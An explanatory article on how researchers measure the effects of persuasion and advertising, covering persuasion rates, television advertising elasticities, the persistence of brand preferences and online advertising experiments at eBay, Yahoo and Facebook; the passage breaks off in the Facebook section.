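# How much persuasion and marketing change what people buy, do and vote for

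## How the effect of persuasion is measured

In economics, persuasion means sending a message to change what someone else does. Advertisers, political campaigns, broadcasters and charities do this on a vast scale, and researchers have measured the effects of many of their efforts. How much do these messages change what people buy, do and vote for? And if skilled humans have only a limited effect, how much more could a better persuader achieve, such as the AI systems that some forecasters expect to become more persuasive than any human?

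*Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2010) reviews the evidence on consumers, voters, donors and investors. It counts a message as persuasive if the sender has at least a potential interest in changing the receiver's behaviour. This definition covers plain information, such as a shop's price list, as well as advertising jingles, but excludes payments and coercion.

### Why exposed and unexposed people differ

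Comparing people who saw an advertisement with people who did not can mislead, because the two groups usually differed already. A shoe company pays to reach people who have been searching for shoes, and many of them would have bought a pair anyway. Most viewers of a conservative news channel already leaned conservative when they started watching. Comparing sales at different times can also mislead, because companies advertise more when they expect to sell more. Toy makers, for example, advertise most in December, when toys would sell well regardless. Studies that correlate total advertising with total sales often find large effects, but DellaVigna and Gentzkow consider them hard to interpret because firms choose when and how much to spend.

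Researchers can try to correct the comparison by matching each person who saw the ad with a similar person who did not. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) tested such corrections against randomised experiments at Facebook. In the experiments, the ads raised outcomes close to a purchase by a median of 6%. The estimates from state-of-the-art statistical corrections differed from the experimental results by a median of 62 percentage points, about ten times the median effect.

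A field experiment randomly assigns real advertising, contact or messages to people in their ordinary lives. The people who get the message and those who don't are therefore alike on average, even in ways that nobody recorded. Any later difference between them comes from the message or from chance. Chance differences shrink as the groups grow, but in advertising tests they can obscure the effect even when the groups are very large.

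In a survey experiment, paid or volunteer participants see a message and then answer questions. These experiments are cheap, and the researcher knows that everybody in the treatment group was at least shown the message. But participants may watch a video that they would skip at home, and the outcome is usually a survey answer rather than observed behavior.

When researchers cannot randomise, they look for a natural experiment, an accident of history or geography that can stand in for random assignment. Jun and Lee (2024) work through a Chinese example in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences*. China introduced a new high-school politics curriculum in some provinces earlier than in others, and Cantoni and colleagues later surveyed Peking University students who had started high school between 2006 and 2009. The survey let them compare the change in attitudes from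 one year's intake to the next in provinces that had switched with the change in provinces that had not yet switched. This design, called difference-in-differences, works even if the provinces started from different levels, but it assumes that attitudes would have changed by the same amount without the reform, which nobody can observe.

### Percentage points, elasticities and the persuasion rate

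A percentage point is the unit for the difference between two percentages. A rise from 40% to 43% is 3 percentage points, although it is also a 7.5% rise in the number of people acting. Most experiments first produce an intention-to-treat effect in percentage points, which is the average change among everyone the message was meant for, whether or not they received it. If canvassers knock on 1,000 doors and 300 people answer, the intention-to-treat effect is the average across all 1,000. Leaving out the 700 who did not answer would undermine the randomisation, because people who answer the door differ from people who do not.

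A sponsor deciding whether to pay for the canvass needs that average. Someone who wants to know how strongly the message works on those who hear it has to adjust for exposure, meaning whether, how often and for how long people receive the message. The persuasion rate makes this adjustment and one more, for people who would have acted anyway. DellaVigna and Gentzkow write it as

f = 100 × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

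T is the treatment group and C is the control group. The share of each group that takes the action is yT or yC, and the share that receives the message is eT or eC. The share that would take the action without any message is y0, so 1 − y0 is the share still open to persuasion. Multiplying by 100 turns the result into a percentage.

The formula comes from a simple model, which assumes that people receive the message at random and that it converts a fixed fraction f of those who would not otherwise act. The share of each group that acts is then y0 + e × f × (1 − y0), using that group's value of e. Subtracting the control group's expression from the treatment group's and solving for f gives the formula above, apart from the factor of 100. Researchers seldom observe y0, so they usually use yC instead. This works if few people in the control group received the message, or if the message had little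 effect.

In an invented example, a television channel that favours one party is available in some towns (the treated towns) but not in others (the control towns). The party wins 43% of the vote in the treated towns and 40% in the control towns, an overall effect of 3 percentage points. Half the people in the treated towns watch the channel and nobody in the control towns does, so the effect among viewers is 3/0.5 = 6 points. Without the channel, 60% of people would not have voted for the party, so the persuasion rate is 6/0.6 = 10%.

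All of these figures describe the same votes. If the channel were accused of swaying an election, its owner could say that 97 people in 100 voted as they would have anyway, a critic could say that it converted one in ten of the viewers it could have converted, and they would both be right. If the 3 points came from the other side in a two-party race, the gap between the parties moved by 6 points, which would decide many elections.

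The persuasion rate can differ greatly from other measures of the same effect. DellaVigna and Gentzkow imagine a mailing that raises turnout by 1 percentage point. If only 10% of the intended voters received it, and 80% would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 0.01/(0.1 × 0.2), or 50%. Their review also includes a real case, in which Engelberg and Parsons studied investors at a brokerage. In the three days around a company's earnings announcement, 0.023% of investors traded its shares if their local newspaper covered the earnings, compared with 0.017% if it did not. That is about a third more trading, but the persuasion rate is only 0.01% because very few investors trade any given share in a three-day period.

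The persuasion rate needs a yes-or-no outcome, but sales are a quantity. Marketing researchers therefore use the advertising elasticity, the percentage change in sales that follows a 1% change in advertising. With an elasticity of 0.01, a company that advertises 10% more sells about 0.1% more. Whether the extra advertising is profitable depends on the size of the budget and the profit on each sale. Converting an elasticity into a persuasion rate requires knowing how many people the extra advertising reached and how many of them were already customers.

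### The rates in DellaVigna and Gentzkow's review

DellaVigna and Gentzkow converted the results of field and natural experiments into persuasion rates wherever they could, using data from the 1860s to the 2000s.

| Audience | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | 0.7% (a woman's photograph on a loan offer) | 6.9% (17 clothing catalogues instead of 12, frequent customers) |
| Voters | 1.0% (mailed cards urging people to vote) | 20.4% (personal phone calls urging people to vote) |
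| Donors | 3.7% (a fundraising letter) | 29.7% (a fundraiser at the door) |
| Investors | 0.01% (earnings news in a local newspaper) | the only study |

Two campaigns can have similar persuasion rates even when their effects on vote share differ widely. Gerber, Karlan and Bergan offered people in northern Virginia free subscriptions to *The Washington Post* before the 2005 election for governor, which raised the Democratic vote share in that group by 11.2 points. This is 28 times the 0.4-point effect listed in the review for the arrival of Fox News on local cable. But nearly everyone offered the newspaper took it, while the new channel added few viewers. The persuasion rates, which adjust for this difference in exposure, are about 20% for the newspaper and 12% for Fox News.

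In the catalogue experiment, sending 17 catalogues instead of 12 had a higher persuasion rate among frequent customers (6.9%) than among infrequent ones (4.2%). Yet it raised the number of purchases by only 5% among frequent customers, compared with 14% among infrequent ones. Most frequent customers were going to buy something anyway, and the extra catalogues persuaded a larger fraction of the few who were not.

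The low figures for consumers from mailings are often minimums, because the reviewers did not know how many people had opened the envelope and assumed that everyone had. Many of the high figures for voters measure mobilisation, which means getting people to act on a view they already hold, such as getting sympathisers to vote, rather than persuading opponents to change sides.

The review also contains some evidence on what makes an effect large. Personal contact has a particularly large effect. In New Haven in 1998, the persuasion rate was 15.6% for door-to-door canvassing and 1.0% for cards with the same content. People who know little about a product also respond more. Ackerberg found that, among households that had never bought a new yogurt, one extra commercial a week had as much effect as a 10-cent price cut. Among households that had bought it, the effect of the commercial was a fifth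 as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The persuasion rate also depends on the sender's record. Chiang and Knight tracked voting intentions around newspaper endorsements in the 2000 presidential election. The rate was 6.5% for *The Denver Post*'s endorsement of Al Gore, which surprised its readers, and 2.0% for the *New York Times* endorsement, which was expected. DellaVigna and Gentzkow therefore expect the rate to vary with the quality of the message, the sender's incentives and what the audience already believes.

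### Jun and Lee's correction

The persuasion rate became a standard way of comparing studies. But Jun and Lee (2022) proved in *Identifying the effect of persuasion* that the usual calculation often overstates the share of persuadable people whom a message persuades.

Their argument begins with what each person would do with the message and what the same person would do without it. The causal persuasion rate is the share who would act with the message, among those who would not act without it. Nobody can observe both for one person. Jun and Lee therefore assume that the message never backfires, so that nobody who would have acted anyway is put off by it. The people it moves are then simply those who would act if everyone received it, minus those who would act if no one did:

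causal rate = (share acting if all receive it − share acting if none do) / (1 − share acting if none do)

An experiment would supply both shares directly if everyone in the treatment group received the message and no one in the control group did. But some people will find a way to watch a channel wherever they live, and others will never watch it. A third group, whom econometricians call compliers, will watch it only if it comes with their cable package. Only the compliers' viewing differs between the treatment and control groups, so the whole difference in votes, yT − yC, comes from them. Dividing it by the difference in viewing, eT − eC, gives the average effect on compliers.

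The usual formula then divides that effect, which is for compliers only, by 1 − yC, the share of the entire control group that did not act. Because the numerator and denominator describe different groups, the result is generally not the persuasion rate for either compliers or everyone.

Jun and Lee then derive the lowest causal rate for the whole population that the data allow. The rate is lowest if the message would affect only the compliers. In that case it moves exactly yT − yC of the population, and the rate is (yT − yC)/(1 − yC). This lowest rate equals the usual measure multiplied by eT − eC, which is less than 1 whenever some people do not comply, so the usual measure is then higher than the lowest rate. Whether it also exceeds the true rate depends on how the people who never received the message would have reacted to it, and the experiment provides no information about that.

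In the invented example the floor is 3/60, or 5%, half of the 10% calculated earlier. The ceiling is 53/60, or 88%. It assumes that all of the party's voters in the treated towns were viewers, and that every non-viewer would have voted for the party after watching. In that case 93% would vote for the party if everyone watched, against 40% if no one did. The rate among viewers is also uncertain. It is 10% if they started out as likely to vote for the party as everyone else, but a partisan channel attracts partisans. If 70 in every 100 viewers would have voted for the party anyway, the channel persuaded 6 of the other 30, a rate of 20%.

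Real studies show similar gaps. The published persuasion rate for the New Haven canvassing is 15.6%, but Jun and Lee calculate a lower bound of 4.3% and no useful upper bound. They also recalculated an experiment in which Chen and Yang gave students in China free access to the uncensored internet and encouraged them to use it. Across eleven outcomes, the usual formula gives a median persuasion rate of 101%, which is impossible because the rate is a share of people. For trust in foreign news outlets it gives 158%, while the properly calculated rate among compliers is 82%, which is still a large effect.

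The definition of exposure can distort the estimate just as much. DellaVigna and Gentzkow counted people as exposed to *The Washington Post* unless they had turned down the subscription, which 6% did. Jun and Lee counted people who read a newspaper at least several times a week, a share that the free subscription had raised only from 50% to 56%. They also counted non-voters among the unpersuaded and used a smaller sample. With these three changes, the usual formula gives an impossible persuasion rate of 110%.

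A cautious reader can still use published persuasion rates if exposure is high or if the people reached resemble those who were not. When exposure is low, the intention-to-treat effect is safer to use. Jun and Lee add that an average effect may be small because few people were open to persuasion or because the message was weak. Better targeting might help in the first case and a better message in the second.

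### Decay, missing studies and the gap between words and acts

The effect of a message also shrinks over time, which researchers call decay. An effect of 4 points that halves every week is down to a quarter of a point after four weeks, so two studies of the same advertisement can disagree because one team surveyed people the next day and the other a month later. In Texas, a candidate for governor let researchers randomise when each media market saw the campaign's advertisements. According to DellaVigna and Gentzkow, daily surveys showed strong effects on voters' opinions of the candidates that soon faded. In *Misperceptions about Others*, Bursztyn and Yang (2021) reviewed experiments that corrected people's false beliefs about other groups and found that the corrections sometimes changed behaviour, but often only immediately afterwards. Decay doesn't matter for a donation made at the door,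 which is complete before the effect can fade, but a campaign that advertises in September needs the effect to last until November.

Publication bias pushes the averages up. Journals and authors prefer large or statistically significant results, and other results often go unpublished. Suppose an advertisement truly moves people by 1 point, and each study of it has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 1 point. A positive estimate is then significant only if it is nearly 2 points or more, so every significant positive estimate that gets published is at least about double the true effect.

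Looking only at statistically significant results can make advertising seem much more effective than it is. *The Effectiveness of Digital Interventions on COVID-19 Attitudes and Beliefs* (2022) covers 819 randomised experiments with advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, including those that found no significant effect. Seventy results were significant at the 5% level, but about 41 would have been significant by chance even if none of the advertisements worked. After a correction for the number of tests, 27 remained significant. The other experiments do not prove that their advertisements failed, since a small effect is easy to miss.

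Most experiments measure a marginal effect, which is the change caused by a little more or less persuasion, rather than the total effect of all of it. The catalogue study compared sending 17 catalogues with sending 12, so it did not measure the effect of sending none. If a famous brand trims its advertising for a year and loses no customers, that does not show how it would have fared without fifty years of advertising. Later messages usually add less than the first ones, so a small marginal effect is compatible with a large total effect. Two rival campaigns may also each win over many voters without changing the election result, and an experiment that removes one leaflet from one campaign will not measure how many voters the two won over. The persuasion rate is an average over the people a message reached, so a channel that converted 10% of its first audience may not convert 10% of the next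 one.

Finally, what people say can differ from what they do. People tell interviewers that they voted when they did not, or that they intend to buy something they never buy, and it is easy to speak well of a product just after a message has praised it. In *Persuasion*, the working-paper version of their review, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009) left out research that relies mainly on self-reported attitudes, and they point out that turnout studies can avoid the problem by using public voting records. Secret ballots leave no public record of each person's choice, so researchers studying individual votes have to ask people how they voted. Measuring attitudes can also miss a change in behaviour. The Virginians who received *The Washington Post* showed no significant change in their political knowledge or opinions, yet more of them reported voting for the Democrat.

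## Television advertising and the market shares of consumer brands

Shops scan nearly all the groceries they sell, so researchers can count purchases instead of asking people about them. In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021) used such records from 12,671 shops between 2010 and 2014 to measure how television advertising affects sales of 288 American brands. They started with the 500 best-selling brands in data from the research company Nielsen and kept those they could match to records of television commercials. Most of the 288 were established products, such as Gatorade. The median brand spent $10.5 million a year on television advertising and had annual sales of $341 million.

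### Comparing shops across a television border

The researchers fitted the same equation separately to each brand:

log(sales) = β × log(1 + A) + effects of prices, rivals' advertising, the shop, the season and the month

A is the brand's stock of advertising in the local television market: this week's advertising plus 90% of last week's, 81% of that from the week before, and so on for 52 weeks. A commercial therefore loses half its effect in six or seven weeks. The coefficient β is very nearly the advertising elasticity, and it includes sales the advertising brings in over the following year.

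The shop effect removes lasting differences in a brand's popularity between places. The season and month effects remove regular peaks and nationwide changes in sales. The remaining variation shows whether a brand sold better than usual where it had recently advertised more than usual.

This comparison would still be misleading if companies could quickly shift advertising to wherever demand was about to rise. Shapiro and colleagues argue that this is difficult because companies buy as much as 80% of their airtime well in advance, often in bulk, and later have to choose from the slots that are left.

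As a check, the researchers compared shops on either side of the borders between television markets, which are the smallest areas for which a company can buy airtime. Suppose a soup maker expects strong demand in a large city and buys extra commercials there. A small town at the edge of the city's television market gets them too, although the soup maker was not thinking of that town. A similar town a few miles away, in the next market, does not get them.

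For each brand, Shapiro and colleagues kept only the shops in counties along such borders. They adjusted sales for each shop's usual level, the usual seasonal pattern and anything that affected both sides of a border in the same month, such as a cold spell. They then checked whether sales rose more on the side where advertising had risen more. The method assumes that sales on the two sides would otherwise have moved in parallel. It would also understate the effect if many people saw commercials on one side and shopped on the other. But in an earlier study of cigarette and e-cigarette purchases, Tuchman found that households in border counties made only 3% of these purchases outside their own television market.

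The border comparison leaves out nearly 80% of the data, so the main results come from the full set of shops. The two methods give nearly the same median elasticity, 0.0136 at the borders and 0.0140 overall.

### Small effects and unprofitable advertising

At the median elasticity of 0.014, a brand that advertises 10% more sells about 0.14% more. The mean elasticity was 0.023. A tenth of the brands had estimates above 0.09, but more than a quarter had negative ones. The estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero for 66% of brands, detectably positive for 26% and detectably negative for 7%.

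Noisy data could produce many inconclusive results even if advertising worked well. Shapiro and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 157 brands with at least a 50% chance of showing a significant result if the true elasticity was 0.05. The median among these brands was even lower, at 0.0085, and 65% of the estimates were still indistinguishable from zero. None reached 0.1, which suggests that the largest estimates in the full sample are due in large part to chance.

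In the same data, a 1% price cut raised the median brand's sales by about 1.6%, more than a hundred times the effect of a 1% increase in advertising, although a price cut also costs far more.

Whether a small effect on sales is profitable depends on how much the advertising costs. For a brand with the median sales and advertising budget, 10% more advertising costs about $1.05 million a year. At an elasticity of 0.014, it raises sales by 0.14%, or about $480,000. If the manufacturer's profit is 30% of the shelf price, it earns about $140,000 on those sales and loses 86 cents of every extra dollar it spends on advertising.

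In a fuller calculation, Shapiro and colleagues compared each brand's advertising in a given week with no advertising that week, leaving the rest of the schedule unchanged. With a 30% profit margin, the median return was −88%, and 88% of brands lost money on the week's advertising. Even with a 40% margin, 83% lost money.

Returns were higher when the researchers compared a brand's whole schedule with no advertising, because the first commercials raise sales more than later ones. At the 30% margin, 34% of brands had a positive return, though the median return was still −57%. These figures are much less certain, and for 58% of brands the researchers could not tell from the data whether the whole schedule made or lost money.

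Shapiro and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why so many companies overspend. Managers may fear for their careers if their campaigns turn out to be unprofitable, or they may believe inflated estimates of what advertising achieves. Both explanations seemed plausible from the researchers' conversations with managers.

### Why earlier estimates were higher

In the 1980s, researchers could randomise television advertising household by household. *Case Studies in Advertising* describes the system, which the market research company IRI ran in specially wired test towns. Two matched groups of households received different commercials over the same cable network, and scanners recorded what each group bought. An advertiser could increase advertising to one group and hold it constant for the other.

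Lodish and colleagues analysed 389 of these split-cable tests in 1995 and found an average elasticity of 0.05 for established products, about twice the mean for the 288 brands. As Shapiro and colleagues point out, these results came from randomised tests, and the researchers almost certainly did not select them for being large or significant. But each test had at most about 3,000 households, so individual results were probably imprecise. Knowledge at Wharton's *How and When Advertising Works* gives an average sales increase of 18% from Lodish's tests, but this counts only the advertisements that worked.

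Averages across published studies were higher still. Sethuraman, Tellis and Briesch (2011) collected 751 short-term and 402 long-term advertising elasticities from 56 studies published between 1960 and 2008. The short-term elasticities averaged 0.12 and the long-term ones 0.24, which is ten times the mean for the 288 brands.

Part of the difference comes from studies that did not fully separate the effect of advertising from the reasons companies advertised. When Shapiro and colleagues left out their controls for shop, season and month, their median elasticity doubled to 0.030, which is a large error but far too small to explain a tenfold gap.

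Publication bias probably explains much of the rest. It inflates the least precise studies most, because they need the largest estimates to reach significance. Korkames, Stanley and Stremersch (2025), in *Meta-analysis of advertising effectiveness*, found this pattern in 538 elasticities from 40 studies. They corrected for it by estimating how the reported elasticity rises with its standard error, then calculating the predicted elasticity at a standard error of zero.

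The simple average of the short-term elasticities was 0.09. Giving precise estimates more weight reduced it to 0.004, and correcting for publication bias reduced it to 0.0008. The same two steps reduced the long-term average from 0.14 to 0.05 and then to 0.03. That last figure is based on only 42 estimates and its standard error is also 0.03, so it is compatible both with no effect and with the 0.05 from the split-cable tests. Researchers may be dropping weak results before they submit anything. Journals may not be the main source of the bias, because the unpublished papers in the collection reported slightly larger elasticities than the published ones.

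Advertising elasticity also varies around the overall average, depending on the product and medium. After correcting for bias, Korkames and colleagues estimated elasticities between 0.003 and 0.10 for most realistic cases. Elasticity was higher for entertainment and for products in a growing market, and internet advertising had the highest elasticity of any medium. Estimates were near 0.10 only when several of these conditions applied at once.

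Advertising may also have become less effective since the 1980s, which is how Shapiro and colleagues interpret the gap between their results and those of the split-cable tests. The evidence for such a decline is mixed. In *An Update of Real-World TV Advertising Tests*, Hu, Hayati and colleagues extended the split-cable analysis to tests completed up to 2008. Earlier tests in that series had suggested that advertising for established products became more effective after the mid-1990s. Korkames and colleagues found no decline over time in reported elasticities.

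### What doubling the advertising does to market share

Suppose a brand with 20% of its market permanently doubles its advertising. With a constant elasticity, this multiplies its sales by 2 raised to the power of the elasticity. If the elasticity is 0.01, sales rise by about 0.7%. For every 100 units the market sold before, the brand now sells 20.14 instead of 20. If rivals' sales stay the same, the market total rises to 100.14 and the brand's share to 20.1%. With an elasticity of 0.1, the brand's sales rise by about 7% and its share reaches 21.1%.

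| Estimate | Elasticity | Rise in sales | Share, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sethuraman and colleagues, long-term average | 0.24 | 18% | 22.8% |
| Sethuraman and colleagues, short-term average | 0.12 | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Lodish and colleagues, average | 0.05 | 3.5% | 20.6% |
| Korkames and colleagues, long-term average | 0.03 | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Shapiro and colleagues, median | 0.014 | 1.0% | 20.2% |

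So even at the largest average in the table, doubling the brand's advertising would raise its market share by less than 3 points. But these figures are extrapolations, because the data contain little direct evidence about a doubling. After Shapiro and colleagues removed the usual patterns, the median brand's stock of advertising varied by only about 3% of its average level.

The example also assumes that rivals do not respond. If every brand doubled its advertising and gained 0.7% in sales, market shares would stay the same, even though the advertising had persuaded some people to buy more.

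Shapiro and colleagues found little sign, on average, that rivals' advertising directly takes customers away from a brand. When a brand's largest competitor advertised more, the effect on the brand's own sales was undetectable in 79% of cases, positive in 10% and negative in 10%. A commercial for one cola may take buyers from another, or it may remind people that they would like a cola.

Competing commercials may instead weaken each other. The marketing guide *Brand Marketing* summarises a 2008 study by Danaher, Bonfrer and Dhar, which found that a brand's advertising elasticity falls when rivals advertise in the same week. According to the study, each brand's advertising would get a larger response if all the brands cut back. An elasticity measured while rivals are advertising may therefore understate the effect the same advertising could have alone.

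### Whether decades of advertising built the shares

A more serious objection is that these elasticities may not capture the full effect of advertising. They measure marginal effects that appear within a year, but decades of earlier commercials may have made the brands popular. The method could not detect this because the shop effects remove any lasting regional differences in a brand's popularity, including those that past advertising created. Even the comparison with no advertising assumes that the effect of old commercials disappears after a year.

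Brands differ widely in popularity from place to place. In a presentation on consumer brands, Gentzkow showed that Folgers coffee had 59% of sales in its strongest American market and 16% in its weakest. Maxwell House's share ranged from 46% to 4%.

Some of these differences go back more than a century. *Brand history, geography and the persistence of brand shares* (Bronnenberg, Dhar and Dubé, 2009) studied 34 types of packaged goods in the 50 largest American cities. Many of the brands began in the late 1800s, when companies could not yet launch a product nationwide and expanded from city to city. For six product types, the researchers could date each leading brand's arrival in each city, and the brands that arrived first generally still had the largest shares there. *The Formation of Consumer Brand Preferences* (Bronnenberg and Dubé, 2016), a later review, reports that a brand's share was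 on average 20 percentage points higher in its home market than in markets more than 2,500 miles away.

Leading brands lose their place more often than is popularly believed. When Golder examined 100 product categories, only 23% of the 1923 leaders still led in 1997. A trade magazine had reported in 1983 that 20 of 25 leading brands from 1923 were still on top, but its list was mostly food brands.

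A brand could keep its lead in a region because people there had come to prefer it, or because it had better shelf space and lower prices there. Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow (2010), in *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, separated these explanations by studying people who moved. A family that moves to another state meets new shops, prices and commercials at once, but brings its past with it. The researchers matched the purchases of 38,098 households in 238 product categories to a survey of where the shoppers had lived. For the two leading brands in each category, they calculated

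relative share = (mover's share − birth state's share)/(new state's share − birth state's share)

Each share is the top brand's fraction of all purchases of the two brands. A relative share of 0 means the mover still shops like people in the birth state, and 1 means the mover shops like lifelong residents of the new state.

As soon as people moved to another state, the top brand's share of their purchases closed about 60% of the gap between their old state and their new one. Half of the remaining gap took more than 20 years to close, and a difference was still detectable after 50 years. For example, if a shopper leaves a state where the top brand gets 70% of purchases for one where it gets 50%, the brand's share of that shopper's purchases drops from 70% to 58% at once. About 25 years later, it has fallen only to 54%.

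Two checks count against the possibility that people who move had unusual tastes all along. Households that moved during the study had shopped much like other people in their birth state until they left. And when a pair of brands came onto the market only after someone had moved, that person's birth state had no detectable effect on which brand they bought. The preferences of people who moved after the age of 25 also gradually changed, so childhood does not fix them for life.

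Bronnenberg and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each year's purchases add to a stock of "brand capital" that makes the same choice more likely later. They estimate that this stock loses only 2.6% of its value a year, so half of it remains after 26 years. Such slow change is very hard to detect in an ordinary marketing test. In the model, if a brand with half the market cuts its price by about 15% for a year, its share rises to 56.2%, then falls back to 50.1% when the cut ends. A temporary increase in advertising could have an equally small lasting effect.

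This evidence supports part of the objection, because brand preferences can last for decades. But in the same model, habit alone does not multiply a small effect by much. If the price cut were permanent, the share would rise from 50% to about 56% at first and eventually to 60%, so the final gain is only 1.6 times the immediate one. If advertising worked the same way, decades of it would raise an elasticity from 0.014 to only about 0.02.

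The accumulated effect could be larger because shops often give popular brands more shelf space, which brings in customers who have no habit yet. The timing of advertising could matter even more. Sethuraman and colleagues found higher advertising elasticities for products early in their life cycle, when few people have a settled preference. In a simulation by Bronnenberg and colleagues, a brand that enters five years after its rival needs 60% of the shelf space, or a price about 15% lower, for more than a decade to catch up. Advertising that wins customers for a new brand could therefore be worth far more than the same advertising for an old one.

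It is still unclear how much of this lasting preference comes from advertising. Bronnenberg and colleagues found that past experience influenced purchases more in heavily advertised categories, which could mean that old commercials still affect shoppers. But companies may also choose to advertise more where customers are loyal. They also found that preferences persisted substantially even in categories with little advertising, so an early brand may have kept its customers just because they had bought it before.

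## Experiments with online advertising at eBay, Yahoo and Facebook

Online platforms can choose at random which individuals see an advertisement, and retailers can often trace what each of them buys afterwards. Some experiments of this kind cover millions of people, far more than the split-cable television tests did. Companies can also judge online advertising without an experiment, by counting the purchases that follow a click, but this method was badly misleading at eBay.

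### eBay's paid search advertisements

Search engines show ordinary results, which are free for the listed companies, alongside advertisements, which companies pay for each time someone clicks. A shopper who clicks on an eBay advertisement and buys a guitar might have gone to eBay anyway, even though the advertisement seems to have produced the sale.

Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, switched off eBay's search advertisements to measure how many ad clicks would have come anyway. They tested searches that included the company's name, such as "tablet computer ebay", separately from all others. People who search for a company by name are usually trying to reach its site already, and when eBay stopped advertising on its own name, 99.5% of the clicks it gave up came back through the ordinary results. The researchers found no measurable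 short-term benefit from these advertisements.

Advertisements on other searches had a better chance of working, because someone who searches for "tablet computer" may not have thought of eBay. The researchers could not randomise these advertisements person by person, because search engine companies hide which search led to a click on an ordinary result, so eBay could not follow searchers who had not seen its advertisements. Instead, they switched off the advertisements in a random selection of the 210 media markets in the United States and compared sales in those markets with sales in the rest of the country.

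eBay lost 63 cents of every dollar it spent on the advertising, a return on investment of −63% (95% confidence interval −124% to −3%). Without the experiment, a simple regression of sales on advertising spending would have put the return above 4,100%, or above 1,600% after adjusting for region and date. These estimates are so high because eBay's spending on clicks rises whenever more people are searching for things to buy, and many of those people would have bought from eBay anyway.

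eBay's managers had not known the true return. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, infer from an early draft of the eBay study that the company had relied on non-experimental methods that severely overstated it. In that draft the estimated return was −68%, but the confidence interval reached +16%, so even an experiment involving tens of millions of dollars had not quite ruled out a profit.

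The advertisements did lead new and infrequent eBay users to buy more, but they had no such effect on frequent users. Ackerberg had found the same pattern with yogurt commercials. At eBay, frequent users' clicks accounted for most of the cost of the advertisements.

eBay was already famous and appeared near the top of the ordinary results for many searches. A little-known shop that appears on the fifth page of results would not get its clicks back for free, so the experiment does not show that search advertising fails for everyone.

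### A retailer's customers on Yahoo

Counting clicks overstated the effect of eBay's advertising, but it can also understate the effect of advertising. Lewis and Reiley (2014), in *Online ads and offline sales*, matched 1.6 million customers of a large retailer to their Yahoo accounts and randomly assigned them to a group that could see the retailer's display advertisements or to a control group. They then compared the two groups' purchases online and in the retailer's shops.

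The advertisements raised purchases by 5%, enough to make a profit. Purchases in shops accounted for 93% of the increase, and people who never clicked on an advertisement accounted for 78% of it. A manager who looked only at online sales, or only at people who clicked, would have missed most of the effect.

Comparing customers who saw the advertisements with those who did not would have been even less accurate. It would have underestimated the effect by three times the experimental estimate, so the advertisements would have appeared to reduce sales.

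In a later and larger experiment with the same retailer, 84% of the extra sales were made in physical shops, according to INFORMS's *Over 80% of online ad effect is on offline sales*. This time the researchers showed the control group "control ads", which often promote a charity, to identify who in that group would have seen the real campaign. This let them leave out people who never visited the site, whose purchases only add noise.

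### Why millions of people may not be enough

An experiment may detect an effect of advertising without showing whether the advertising was worth its cost. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), Lewis and Rao analysed 25 online experiments with American retailers and financial companies, which had spent $2.8 million on the campaigns.

They illustrate the problem with a typical two-week campaign that costs 14 cents per person, using median figures from the 19 retail experiments. The retailer's sales average $7 per person in that time, but people buy infrequently and spend a lot when they do, so the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual amounts vary around the average) is $75. If half of each sale is profit, the campaign has to raise sales by 28 cents per person to break even, and by 35 cents to earn a 25% return. An extra 35 cents is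 a 5% increase in sales, but less than one two-hundredth of the standard deviation.

With N people in each group, the standard error of the difference in average sales is

75 × √(2/N) dollars

With a million people in each group, the standard error is about 11 cents. An effect of 35 cents is 3.3 times as large, so the experiment would distinguish it from zero about 95% of the time. With 100,000 people in each group, the standard error is 34 cents, and the experiment would miss the effect 74% of the time.

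Finding out whether the campaign was profitable is much harder. A campaign with a 25% return and one that only breaks even differ by 7 cents per person, which is less than the standard error even with two million people in the experiment. Lewis and Rao set as their standard a difference of three standard errors, which an experiment would detect 91% of the time. The total number of people needed is then 36 × (75/difference)², with the difference in dollars:

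| What the experiment has to tell apart | Difference in sales per person | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| No effect and breaking even | 28 cents | 2.6 million |
| Breaking even and a 50% return | 14 cents | 10 million |
| Breaking even and a 25% return | 7 cents | 41 million |
| Breaking even and a 10% return | 2.8 cents | 258 million |
| Breaking even and a 5% return | 1.4 cents | 1.03 billion |

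Each time the difference halves, the required sample quadruples. The last row requires a sample about three times the population of the United States. A 5% return matters because, on a two-week investment, it amounts to more than 100% a year.

Only ten of the 25 real experiments could reliably distinguish a break-even campaign from one with no effect. Only three could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even, and none could do so for a 10% return. The median confidence interval for the return was about 100 percentage points wide, so a campaign that appeared to break even might have lost half its cost or made a 50% profit.

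Controlling for each person's past purchases can remove as much as 40% of the variance in sales, but even removing half of it would improve precision no more than doubling the sample would. Following people for longer can make the estimate less precise, because an extra week adds more noise than signal if its effect is less than half the average weekly effect so far. Experimenters therefore have a good reason to stop measuring early, which makes slow effects, like those discussed for consumer brands, especially hard to find.

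Lewis and Rao also imagined a Super Bowl commercial that could be shown to a random half of the game's 100 million viewers. A company with a 50% profit margin would need annual revenue of at least $2.08 billion to afford it. But if the company's revenue was above $1.73 billion, its sales would ordinarily vary too much for the experiment to distinguish a 5% return from breaking even. Any company that could afford the commercial would therefore be too large to learn whether it had earned that return.

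Online advertisements are so cheap that they can be profitable even when their effect is almost impossible to measure. If an advertisement costs half a cent per viewer and each sale brings a $30 profit, it pays for itself by persuading one viewer in 6,000. But companies can keep wasting money on advertising when they can't easily tell whether it works, and Lewis and Rao found that otherwise similar companies in the same industry spend vastly different amounts on it. The calculation also applies mainly to large, established companies, since a successful campaign for a new product can raise its sales by a much larger percentage.

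### How far Facebook's non-experimental estimates were off

A comparison without randomisation has to be almost free of error to detect effects this small. If an advertisement has to persuade one viewer in 6,000, and the people who saw it were already 1 percentage point more likely to buy the product than those who did not, that difference is 60 times as large as the effect.

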